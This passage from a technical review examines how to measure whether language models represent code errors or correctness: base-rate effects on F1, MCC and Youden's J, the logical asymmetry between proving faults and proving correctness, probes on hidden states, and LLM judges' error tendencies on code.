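The same calculation can produce the opposite gap. Suppose 80% of the programs were correct, as in one of the datasets that Campos and colleagues used, and both features kept their thresholds and their two rates. The error feature's F1 would then be about 0.34 and the correctness feature's about 0.83. A researcher using that test set might have concluded that models represent correctness but not error.

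Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is another safe choice. It equals $(J+1)/2$, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as Youden's J. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for it on practical grounds. Their concern is choosing a judge to compare how often different language models produce some kind of output, such as a faulty program. If the true share of faulty programs is $x$, the judge will flag a share

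$$y = TPR\cdot x + FPR\cdot(1-x)$$

and a true difference $\Delta x$ between two models will show up as $\Delta y = J\,\Delta x$. If one model's programs were faulty 20 percentage points more often than another's, the Gemma-2 error feature would show a difference of about 0.2 points, and the correctness feature would show about 4. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, picking the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1.

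The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four cells of the table:

$$MCC = \frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because it stays the same when the positive and negative labels are swapped and because they can set it to 0 for a rule that always gives the same answer. For the Gemma-2 features, the MCC is 0.04 for error and 0.20 for correctness.

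Changing the measure from F1 to MCC often changes which classifier looks better. Yao and Shepperd (2020), in *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, reviewed experiments on predicting which parts of a software system contain defects. In the eight studies that reported both measures, the classifier with the better F1 had the worse MCC in 23% of 4,017 pairwise comparisons. They also constructed three small examples in which the classifier with the highest F1, 0.52, does worse than chance.

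MCC still depends partly on the base rate. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows that MCC equals J multiplied by a factor that depends on the class sizes and on how many items the classifier puts in each class. If two classifiers have the same J, the one that splits the items less evenly between the classes has the higher MCC. The error feature split them so unevenly that its MCC is more than three times its J. Reporting both rates at a stated threshold avoids this problem, and readers can calculate the other measures from them.

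Measures that depend on the base rate can be useful. Siblini et al. (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, consider precision-based measures better suited than AUROC to problems with very unequal classes, although only AUROC is unaffected by the class ratio. A developer who reviews flagged programs needs to know how many of the flags will be right, and that depends on how many programs are faulty. Precision and F1 help with this when the test set has the same base rate as the developer's own work. They are unsuitable for comparing how well a model represents two classes of different sizes.

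### Gaps that remain

The base rate accounts for the gap between Gemma-2's F1 scores, but it can't explain every gap between detecting faults and confirming correctness. On supercomputer programs, for example, Claude with the original prompt flagged 97.7% of the faulty programs and accepted 45.2% of the correct ones. Each rate is calculated within one class, so adding more faulty programs of the same kind would leave both unchanged. J was 0.43, well above the 0 that Claude would have scored by flagging every program.

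Those results also show that a classifier shouldn't be dismissed just because its F1 is lower than the blind rule's. About 81% of the programs were faulty, so flagging all of them would have given an F1 of about 0.89. With the sceptical prompt, Claude's F1 was only 0.853, but its J was 0.70, much better than with the original prompt. The 113 false alarms among 116 correct programs are therefore stronger evidence against Gemma-2's error feature at its published threshold than the 0.003 by which it missed the baseline.

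The choice of threshold could still explain why Claude's two rates differed. To rule this out, a researcher could measure what share of faulty programs a classifier catches while flagging at most 5% of correct ones, and what share of correct programs it accepts while accepting at most 5% of faulty ones. If the two shares differ, the cause must be the shape of the score distributions rather than the base rate or an arbitrary threshold.

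## The view that one violation settles the matter

A gap that remains after balancing the classes and adjusting the thresholds must come from the shape of the score distributions. A simple argument for expecting a lopsided shape is that one failing input is enough to show that a program is faulty, while showing that it is correct requires knowing that it succeeds on every input the specification allows. On this view, the gap comes from the meanings of "faulty" and "correct", so people who check programs should show it as much as language models do.

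### One input or all of them

Let $f(x)$ be a program's output on input $x$, and let $R(x,y)$ mean that the specification accepts $y$ as an output for $x$. Then

$$\text{faulty:}\ \ \exists x\ \neg R(x,f(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{correct:}\ \ \forall x\ R(x,f(x))$$

where $\exists x$ means "for at least one allowed input" and $\forall x$ means "for every allowed input". An input on which the program fails is a counterexample, and it proves the first statement and refutes the second. An input on which the program succeeds usually proves neither. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second. It gives the right answer for 1 and 2, for 3 and 7, and for every other pair in ascending order. A single run on 5 and 4 shows that it is faulty.

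The best-known statement of this point is in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs ...". He reached this conclusion by considering a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are $2^{54}$ such multiplications, about 18 million billion, and each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

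A tester can confirm a function that has only a few possible inputs by trying them all, so "never" is too strong if taken literally. But Dijkstra was writing about mechanisms with far too many inputs for that, and only about treating them as black boxes, where the tester sees just what goes in and what comes out. He concluded that anyone who wants to demonstrate correctness has to look inside. In *Structured programming*, he used the same sentence to argue that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text.

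Karl Popper described the same asymmetry in science. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), he argued that a theory that passes a test has only temporary support, because a later test may overthrow it, whereas a false prediction also falsifies the theory it follows from. He traced this to the logical form of universal statements, which single observations can contradict but never establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* connects the two arguments but adds that scientists revise the hypothesis after a failed experiment, while programmers revise the program after a failed test and keep the specification.

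Popper also held that no disproof of a theory is ever conclusive in practice, since someone can always doubt the experimental result. An apparent violation by a program can be doubted too, because the test may check for the wrong output or the specification may leave open which outputs are right. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) ran into the second problem when they had a language model search for inputs on which two programs behave differently. If a task asks for a list of positions without fixing their order, one program may return [3, 4] and another [4, 3], and neither is wrong. Allamanis and Yin needed a further step to filter out such spurious counterexamples.

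### Trying inputs in turn

Computability theory, the study of what programs can compute in principle, makes the asymmetry precise. Suppose that the program stops on every allowed input, that a tester can list those inputs in order, and that some procedure always decides whether a given output is right. The tester runs the program on each input in turn and checks the output. If the program is faulty, the first input it gets wrong has some position $k$ in the list, so the tester finds it after $k$ runs. If the program is correct and the list is infinite, the tester keeps checking forever without confirming that the program is correct.

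Methods other than trying inputs can confirm that some programs are correct, but no method can do this for every correct program. To see why, take any program $M$ that needs no input, and build a second program from it. The second program takes a whole number $n$, runs $M$ for $n$ steps, and returns 1 if $M$ has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. Its specification requires it to always return 0. It always stops, and anyone can check its outputs, so it meets all the conditions above. It is correct if and only if $M$ never stops.

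Suppose some procedure eventually confirmed every correct program and never confirmed a faulty one. Anyone could then find out whether $M$ stops by running $M$ and the procedure side by side. Either $M$ stops, or the procedure confirms that it never will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question for every $M$, so the supposed procedure can't exist.

This is a stronger claim than the more familiar one that correctness is undecidable. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) derives the undecidability of correctness from Rice's theorem, a general result about what programs can determine about other programs' behaviour. Undecidability applies equally to faultiness, because a procedure that could always decide whether a program is correct could also decide whether it is faulty. The stronger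 claim is that a tester can eventually confirm the fault in every faulty program but cannot confirm the correctness of every correct one.

The proof shows that no single method can confirm correctness for all programs, but people do prove individual programs correct, sometimes using a machine to check their proofs.

### Programs that never stop

The argument assumed that the program always stops. If it runs forever on an input for which it should have given an answer, it is faulty, but a tester may never be able to prove that by watching it, because however long the tester waits, the program might still finish later.

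In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) give definitions that separate such faults from the rest. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is the set $Q$ of runs that behave as required.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for example that the program never stops with a wrong answer. If a run $\sigma$ violates it, the bad thing has happened by some step $i$, and no continuation $\beta$ can undo it:

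$$\sigma\notin Q\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\beta:\ \sigma_i\,\beta\notin Q$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the program stops. However a run begins, some continuation would still satisfy the property:

$$\forall\alpha\ \exists\beta:\ \alpha\beta\in Q$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite beginning. So no finite stretch of a run can violate a liveness property.

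Full correctness combines the two, since the program must never stop with a wrong answer and must also stop. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part in this way. A finite observation can expose a violation of the safety part only. For stopping on a given input, the asymmetry is reversed, because seeing the program stop confirms that it does, while no amount of waiting can show that it never will. Once programs may run forever, no general procedure can expose every faulty program either. A program required only to stop is faulty exactly when it never does, and a procedure that could always confirm this would again contradict Turing's result.

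In practice, testers get around the problem with a time limit. "Answers within 60 seconds" is a safety property, since a violation is visible after 60 seconds. Valentin and colleagues used that limit in their experiments, and most code benchmarks also set a time limit. Reading the program can also reveal an endless loop, for example when nothing inside the loop changes its condition. The exception matters more for programs meant to run indefinitely, such as servers, which are typically required to respond to every request eventually.

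### What clean tests are worth

Even if a tester can't confirm correctness, many clean tests should make it more likely, and statistics gives a measure of how much. Suppose a program fails on a share $q$ of the inputs that users will give it, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same source. All $n$ tests come out clean with probability $(1-q)^n$. For a fault on 1 input in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 tests find it is

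$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

so more than a third of such test runs would miss it.

After $n$ clean tests, the tester can ask how high the failure rate could be before such a clean run would have been surprising. With the usual 95% standard, this means solving $(1-q)^n=0.05$, and for large $n$ the solution is

$$q\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above this bound, a clean run would have had a chance of less than 5%.

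| Random tests, all clean | Chance of exposing a fault on 1 input in 1,000 | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

One failed test proves that the failure rate is above zero. Passing tests only lower the upper bound on that rate, and the bound never reaches zero. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure.

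The first row is relevant to the experiments on Gemma-2, because Tahimic and Cheng counted a program as correct if it passed three tests. The benchmark's writers chose those tests by hand, so the 63% doesn't strictly apply. Well-chosen tests can expose far more faults than random ones, but they still miss many. Allamanis and Yin collected about 10,000 model-written programs for LBPP, a newer Python benchmark, and compared them with the benchmark's own solutions. After allowing for spurious counterexamples, they found errors in about 18% of the programs that had passed the benchmark's tests. They prompted the models for varied solutions rather than the best ones, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

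The calculation also depends on the test inputs being similar to those the program will receive in use. A fault that appears only on 29 February barely changes the average failure rate, even though it affects everyone who uses the program that day. The average is irrelevant if an attacker is looking for inputs that make the program fail.

### A sign that only faulty programs have

A classifier doesn't have to run the program. What matters for the argument is that some signs are one-sided, meaning that they occur in some faulty programs and in no correct ones. A failed sound test is such a sign, and so is a line that divides by zero whatever the input. Suppose that a share $c$ of all programs is correct and that a share $s$ of the faulty ones has the sign. If the sign is present, the program is certainly faulty. If it is absent,

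$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{no sign})=\frac{c}{c+(1-c)(1-s)}$$

If half of all programs are faulty, and two thirds of the faulty ones have a sign that no correct program has, then the probability that a program without the sign is correct is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓) = 0.75. To raise that probability to 99% with the same share of faulty programs, the classifier would need a sign that about 99% of faulty programs have.

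A sign like this produces the lopsided score distribution described earlier, in which some faulty programs stand out and the rest look just like correct ones. A classifier that uses only the two-thirds sign can catch 68% of the faulty programs if it is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the correct ones. If it is instead allowed to wrongly accept 5% of the faulty programs, it can accept only 15% of the correct ones.

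But the argument doesn't predict the gap that experimenters usually report. A classifier that flags a program only when it finds the sign present in two-thirds of faulty programs has a fault detection rate of 67% and a correct acceptance rate of 100%. Claude showed the reverse pattern on supercomputer programs with the original prompt, catching nearly all the faulty programs but also flagging more than half of the correct ones. Those false alarms can't have rested on real violations. Signs that appear only in faulty programs make flags trustworthy without making them numerous, so a high fault detection rate combined with many false alarms needs another explanation.

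Claude's results with the sceptical prompt look much more like those a one-sided sign would give. Claude accepted nearly all the correct programs but missed about a quarter of the faulty ones. The prompt required irrefutable evidence, which is close to telling Claude to flag only conclusive signs.

### Comparing programs written for the same task

Valentin and colleagues built a fault detector on a one-sided sign that needs neither a test with a known answer nor a formal specification. They have a language model write several programs for the same task and run them on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for one input, at least one of them is wrong. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the chance that two of its programs, picked at random, disagree on a random input $X$:

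$$I=\Pr\big(f_1(X)\neq f_2(X)\big)$$

The model's error on the task is the chance that one of its programs disagrees with the right answer $f^*(X)$:

$$E=\Pr\big(f_1(X)\neq f^*(X)\big)$$

They prove that $I\le 2E$. *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and longer version of the study, gives the full proof. If both programs are right on an input, they agree on it. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong, and each is wrong with probability $E$, so they disagree with probability at most $2E$. If the model makes no errors on a task, its programs never disagree, so the detector raises no false alarms.

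They tried this on 16 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus, using the 164 tasks in the HumanEval benchmark and 426 tasks from MBPP. Each model wrote ten programs per task. Fuzzing, which makes random changes to existing inputs, produced 1,000 inputs per task. For each input, they drew two of the ten programs at random and compared the outputs. They used the benchmarks' own solutions only to measure how well the method worked.

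On average, disagreement exposed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors, and 66% of those in HumanEval. If a user starts with even odds that a model makes no errors on a task, a clean result raises the chance to about 75%, as in the calculation above. Valentin and colleagues report similarly modest gains from clean results. The average error was 30% across all MBPP tasks and still 19% on those without any disagreement. In HumanEval, it fell from 11% to 5%.

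Their further tests with GPT-4o suggest why the method misses a third of the tasks. Increasing the number of inputs per task from 100 to 10,000 raised the detection rate on MBPP only from 68% to 74%. Increasing the number of programs from two to 50 raised it from 40% to 81%, although writing 50 programs for every task cost about $44, compared with under $2 for two. Sampling more randomly, which makes the programs more varied, also helped a lot. The programs therefore probably share most of the missed errors. If all ten misread the task in the same way, they agree on every input, so testing more inputs won't reveal the error. Some misses may also come from the benchmark, since Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark's task description can be ambiguous or its solution wrong.

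The absence of false alarms also depends on the assumption that every input has exactly one right output. If order doesn't matter, two correct programs that return [3, 4] and [4, 3] would still count as disagreeing.

A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. Suppose nine of the ten programs agree and the tenth differs. The tenth may be faulty, or it may be the only one that handles some unusual input correctly. Flagging all ten could raise nine false alarms, and flagging only the tenth means relying on a majority that can be wrong. The disagreement proves that at least one program is faulty, but it is only fallible evidence about any particular one. A tester with a trusted solution can use a disagreement to identify the faulty program, but that tester already has a correct program.

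The lower bound on error is also loose. Average incoherence on MBPP was 12%, which means the average error must be at least 6%, a fifth of the actual figure. Incoherence is more useful for comparing models. Ranking the 16 models by the share of tasks with disagreements gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the share with errors, with rank correlations of 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval.

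### Conclusive signs can be hard to find

A counterexample proves a fault, but it can be hard to find. If Dijkstra's multiplier had been wrong for a single pair of numbers, multiplying that pair would have proved the fault. A tester who picked pairs at random would have needed about $2^{54}$ attempts on average to find it, which again comes to more than 10,000 years. Confirming correctness is sometimes trivial, even when there are infinitely many possible inputs. If a function should return its input unchanged and consists of one line that does so, a reader can confirm at a glance that it is correct.

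Whether it is easier to show that a given program is faulty or that it is correct therefore depends on how rare the bad inputs are, how readable the code is and whether the checker can run it, not just on the logical form of "faulty" and "correct". Classifiers that read activations or text usually can't run anything, so a counterexample helps them only if they can infer from the code what the program would do. The argument explains a high fault detection rate only if most faulty programs contain a conclusive sign that the classifier can find with the effort available, and only experiments can establish how many do.

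## Whether hidden states reveal a fault or a hard problem

A score can predict which programs will fail without detecting a fault in them. Language models fail more often on hard problems, so a score that only tracks difficulty will be high for most faulty programs and low for most correct ones. An error signal must also separate a faulty program from a correct one for the same problem. The features that Tahimic and Cheng found in Gemma-2 can't do this because they were active before the model had written any code. They could reflect how hard the problem was for the model, but not a fault in its program.

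### Predicting failure before the code exists

A probe can predict a lot about whether a model's program will be correct from the problem alone. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, 444 programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. The model then wrote one program per problem, and 40% passed their tests. A logistic regression on the hidden states predicted whether the programs for new problems would pass, with an AUROC of 0.881.

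Part of the probe's performance could come from prompt length, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.657. To remove its influence, Di Cicco fitted a straight line between prompt length and each of the 2,560 numbers in the hidden state, then subtracted the part that length predicted. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842. More flexible models that used only length, including a small neural network, did no better than 0.657, so the probe must have used something besides length.

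It could easily have relied on how hard the problem was. LiveCodeBench labels its problems easy, medium or hard, and Di Cicco didn't control for these labels. Suppose there were equal numbers of each, and the model solved 80% of the easy problems, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. The overall pass rate would again be 40%, and predicting correctness from the labels alone would give an AUROC of 0.85. The experiment also had only one program per problem, so it couldn't separate difficulty from faults by comparing correct and faulty programs for the same problem.

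A 2026 master's thesis, *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, reports probes on four models, also on LiveCodeBench. AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.86 at the first token of the response and between 0.85 and 0.90 at the last token of the code. Depending on the model, roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the final advantage over guessing was therefore present at the start of the response, before the model had written the program.

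### Ranking problems and ranking programs

Suppose a model writes ten programs for each of two problems. Nine pass on the easy problem and one passes on the hard problem. Suppose also that a score is 0.9 for every program on the easy problem and 0.1 for every program on the hard one, whatever the program contains.

Pooled AUROC compares each of the ten passing programs with each of the ten failing ones, for 100 pairs. The passing program has the higher score in 9 × 9 = 81 pairs and the lower score in one, and the other 18 are ties. Counting each tie as half, pooled AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90. Within-problem AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in which both programs address the same problem. All of these pairs are ties, so within-problem AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

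In general,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}}$$

where $A_{\text{between}}$ is the AUROC for pairs from different problems and $w$ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, $w$ is 0.18. In a test set of about 180 problems, it is below 0.01, so the pairs that test most directly for an error signal hardly affect the pooled figure.

Campos and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC for two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, with some randomness so they would differ, and then assessed its own programs. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and from BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical tasks that use software libraries. For 454 of the LiveCodeBench problems, the models wrote programs in Python, C++ and Java. All programs for a problem went into the same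 part of the data, so no predictor was tested on a problem used to train it.

They compared six predictors.

| Predictor | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Confidence | The probability of the answer Yes when the model has to say whether the program is correct |
| Probe | A logistic regression on the hidden state at the end of that question |
| Linear artificial tomography (LAT) | The program's position along the main direction in which passing and failing programs for the same problem differ |
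| Counterfactual simulation | How strongly part of the program's hidden state pushes the model towards Yes when copied into its assessment of 16 other programs |
| Value probe | A logistic regression on that same part of the hidden state |
| EigenScore | How widely the hidden states of several programs for the same problem spread out |

Counterfactual simulation and the value probe depend on finding the part of the hidden state that controls the model's answer. To find it, Campos and colleagues ran the model on two programs, overwrote part of one hidden state with the corresponding part of the other, and let the model finish:

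$$h_b' = h_b + RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the hidden states for programs $b$ and $s$, and the six columns of $R$ define the part to overwrite. Training adjusted $R$ so that the model's answer about program $b$ became its answer about program $s$. In earlier work on ordinary questions, predictors built this way performed well on unfamiliar data.

On new problems in the language used for training, or on LiveCodeBench as a whole, the predictors that score individual programs had pooled AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.88. When the language changed between training and testing, pooled AUROC was still 0.67 to 0.81, but within-problem AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64, meaning that the predictors ranked a passing program above a failing one for the same problem about 60% of the time. Plain confidence, which needs no labelled programs, had the best within-problem AUROC for Qwen3-Coder, at 0.629.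 LAT did no better, although its training data consists entirely of pairs from the same problem.

EigenScore gives one score per problem, so it can't rank the programs within a problem. Campos and colleagues tested whether it could predict if at least half of a problem's programs would pass. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.504, no better than guessing, while the averaged scores of the other five predictors reached 0.88 to 0.91. Predicting which problems a model will solve is evidently much easier than telling which of its programs are correct.

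In another comparison, which shows this most clearly, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on hidden states from three different points and tested it on new problems in the same language.

| Where the probe reads the hidden state | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
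| End of the program | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| End of the question about correctness | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |

For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe access to the program raised pooled AUROC by 0.004. Anyone who saw only the figure of 0.895 would think that the probe could recognise faulty programs, when a probe that had never seen a program did just as well. (Before any code exists, all programs for a problem should get the same score, for a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. The small departures are presumably numerical noise.)

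The results for gpt-oss are an important exception. With the language unchanged, the trained predictors had within-problem AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.78, and reading the program raised the pooled figure from 0.720 to 0.864. So the hidden states of gpt-oss contain information about the particular program, though it is less clear that this information concerns faults. Many faults, such as stopping a loop one step early, are the same mistake in Java as in Python, so a general error signal should still work when the language changes. But when the language changed, the probe's within-problem AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.609 when it read the end of the question, and from 0.781 to 0.623 when it read the end of the program. The probe may have relied partly on clues specific to one language, such as a style that gpt-oss uses when it is having trouble with a problem.

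Campos and colleagues conclude that such predictors are better for deciding which problems need checking than for choosing among programs. They found the same weakness when they predicted whether the model's own Yes or No answer was right. Within-problem AUROC was again at most about 0.65 after a change of language.

### Pairs that differ only in the fault

Comparing programs written for the same problem rules out the problem's difficulty as an explanation, but the programs can still differ in length, style and algorithm. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* describes an attempt to remove these differences. The researchers copied correct solutions from BigCodeBench and HumanEval and made one small change to each copy, such as replacing a plus with a minus, deleting a statement or returning None. They kept only the copies that failed the benchmark's tests,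 which left about 28,000 for BigCodeBench and 4,600 for HumanEval.

They fitted a correctness direction to these pairs in each of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then scored each new program by its position along that direction. They had expected isolating the fault to give a cleaner correctness signal.

| Test | Guessing | BigCodeBench | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling an original from its faulty copy | 50% | 83.3% | 71.6% |
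| Picking the correct program out of four, with a direction fitted to faulty copies | 25% | 19.6% | 47.6% |
| Picking the correct program out of four, with a direction fitted to models' failed attempts | 25% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

Difficulty can't explain the results for telling originals from faulty copies, because both programs in a pair solve the same problem. Style can't explain much either, since the texts are nearly identical. The hidden states therefore contain some information about the change. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers added faulty copies that had been rewritten, for instance by renaming variables, and the two percentages hardly changed.

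But isolating the fault didn't help to judge ordinary programs. On BigCodeBench, the new direction picked the correct program 19.6% of the time, less often than guessing would. This was partly because the layer that best separated the copies was a poor choice for the benchmark. Choosing the layer using benchmark programs raised the rate to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

One possible reason for the remaining gap is that small mechanical changes often leave odd-looking code, such as an unused variable. A direction fitted to such copies may respond to that oddness, which a model's own mistakes usually lack. The 56.7% may also be too high. The direction behind it was fitted to pairs in which the correct program was the benchmark's own solution and the faulty one was a model's attempt, so it could partly reflect who wrote the program. That would help it pick the correct program if the four test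 programs differ in the same way.

Real bugs don't have the oddness of mechanical changes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) used Java functions before and after a fix. In one example, the buggy version builds a database address and adds a slash even when no database name follows. The researchers ran both versions of each function through two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, and kept the sparse autoencoder features whose strength differed most between versions. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to label functions as buggy or fixed.

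The best F1 was 0.89, on 90 recent bugs. It was 0.76 on Defects4J, which has 488 bugs from open-source projects, and 0.67 on 162 bugs that researchers had inserted into HumanEval solutions. Every bug contributes one buggy and one fixed function, so the classes are balanced and difficulty can't explain the scores. But always answering "buggy" would score 0.667 on balanced classes, so the HumanEval result is no better than that. Melo and colleagues don't make this comparison.

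The 0.89 accuracy comes from a test set of about 36 functions, so it reflects roughly four mistakes. With so few functions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 96%. The researchers also tried every layer and several numbers of features without a separate validation set, so 0.89 may be inflated by picking the best of many test scores.

The Defects4J result, based on about 195 test functions, is more convincing, but its F1 score of 0.76 could come from a classifier that flags 76% of the buggy functions and 24% of the fixed ones, or from one that flags 90% and 47%. Melo and colleagues also caution that the features may reflect superficial patterns in the text, citing earlier work in which sparse autoencoders found equally interpretable features in untrained models.

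### Finding the faulty line

A probe that compares the lines of a single program also controls for problem difficulty. The thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* describes such a test. Its best-known figure, an F1 of 0.96 for whole programs, is only slightly above the 0.93 that always answering "correct" would have scored, because the dataset contained 4,641 correct programs and 663 failing ones.

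To find the faulty lines, the author had another language model repair each failing program with as few changes as possible. The lines changed in the first repair that passed all tests were labeled faulty. In a manual check of 100 examples, nearly 90% of these labels matched the actual location of the bug. The probes scored each token of the original program, and each line took the score of its most suspicious token.

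In failing programs by Qwen3-Coder, the three most suspicious lines included a faulty one 81% of the time, compared with 59% for three random lines. For gpt-oss, the figures were 71% and 38%. These results are some of the better evidence for an error signal, because all the lines in a program belong to the same problem and usually have the same writer.

The random choice is a weak comparison, though. A line counts as faulty if the repair changed any of its tokens, so long lines are more likely to count. They are also more likely to score high, because a line's score is the maximum over its tokens. Choosing the three longest lines might therefore beat chance too. The probes also did much worse when they had to flag lines in a mixture of correct and faulty programs. For Qwen3-Coder, 13.5% of those lines were faulty, and F1 was at most 0.32, compared with 0.24 for flagging every line.

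*CodeCircuit*, which maps how features influence one another, also reports results for individual lines. In instruction-tuned Gemma-2, its AUROC was 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java, while methods based on the model's output probabilities mostly had AUROCs close to 0.5. But at the threshold that catches 95% of the faulty lines, *CodeCircuit* also flags 78 to 81% of the correct ones.

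When the researchers trained the method on one language and tested it on another, AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62. They used GPT-4o to label lines as faulty, so the method partly predicts GPT-4o's labels. Because they compared lines from different problems, differences in difficulty could have contributed to the scores.

### Separating errors, correctness and difficulty

Models probably do represent errors to some extent. Tests on damaged copies, fixed Java functions and the lines of a single program all gave results that difficulty can't explain, and the feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to specific mistakes. But the information about faults is weaker than pooled scores suggest, and much of it disappears when the programs change.

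None of these experiments supports the other half of the view, that models don't represent correctness. A probe that ranks an original above its damaged copy may be responding to the fault in the copy or to the soundness of the original. Within-problem AUROC can't separate the two, since it is the same whichever class is treated as positive. The low F1 of Gemma-2's correctness feature doesn't show that a correctness signal is missing, because the model had not yet written a program whose correctness it could represent.

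A decisive test would use matched pairs of programs. One model writes many programs for each problem, and the researcher keeps one passing and one failing program from every problem that has both. The passing and failing sets are then equal in size and cover the same range of difficulty, and authorship can't distinguish them because the same model wrote every program. The probe, trained on other problems, scores each program separately. The researcher then reports the share of faulty programs the probe flags when it wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones, and the share of correct programs it accepts when it wrongly accepts 5% of the faulty ones.

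The possible explanations predict different results. The middle two rows use the earlier example's assumption that a sign occurs in two thirds of one class and never in the other.

| What the score responds to | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 5% | 5% |
| Signs of error only | 68% | 15% |
| Signs of correctness only | 15% | 68% |
| Both, equally well | Above 5% | About the same as faulty programs flagged |

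It would help to report programs that crash separately from those that return a wrong answer, because a signal that detects only crashes could make the fault detection rate look high. Strong tests also matter, since each faulty program counted as correct makes the comparison less accurate. Most of the necessary data already exists, because Campos and colleagues have up to ten programs per problem from the same model, with test results and hidden states. A researcher could select the pairs and calculate both rates without generating new code.

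## Which way judges err when they read the output

Language models acting as judges err in different directions, even on identical material. Some catch most faulty work but reject too much correct work, while others lean just as strongly towards accepting too much faulty work. If faults were always easier to detect than correctness is to confirm, all judges should lean towards rejection.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten recent models review the same 2,180 changes that coding agents had made to open-source Python projects. They paired every faulty change with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request, so the reviewers could not use the request or the agent to tell which changes were faulty. The reviewers could write and run their own tests. Seven of them (four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3) accepted 77 to 95% of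 the faulty changes. The other three, all OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41 to 58% of the correct ones. Because all ten reviewed the same changes, these opposite tendencies must come from the reviewers.

Neither group was very good at telling correct changes from faulty ones. Youden's J was at most 0.15 for every reviewer, not far above the 0 expected from guessing. The strict reviewers must therefore have accepted roughly a quarter or more of the faulty changes as well. These faults were hard to spot because the agents had tested their own work and submitted it as finished.

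### Judges that reject correct programs

The evidence that judges err toward strictness comes mainly from short programs with known faults. When Jin and Chen asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for more than a verdict on the HumanEval programs, both models rejected more of the correct programs.

| What the prompt asks for | GPT-4o: faulty flagged | GPT-4o: correct accepted | Claude Sonnet 4.5: faulty flagged | Claude Sonnet 4.5: correct accepted |
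|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 73.8% | 97.6% | 73.8% |
| Verdict and explanation | 100% | 41.5% | 98.8% | 65.9% |
| Verdict, explanation and repair | 100% | 26.8% | 99.4% | 64.0% |

The longest prompt eliminated GPT-4o's four false acceptances but raised its false alarms from 43 to 120. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed less but was already stricter on MBPP, where it rejected 58.5% of the correct programs with the plain question and 62.3% with the longest prompt. On both benchmarks, all five models rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest.

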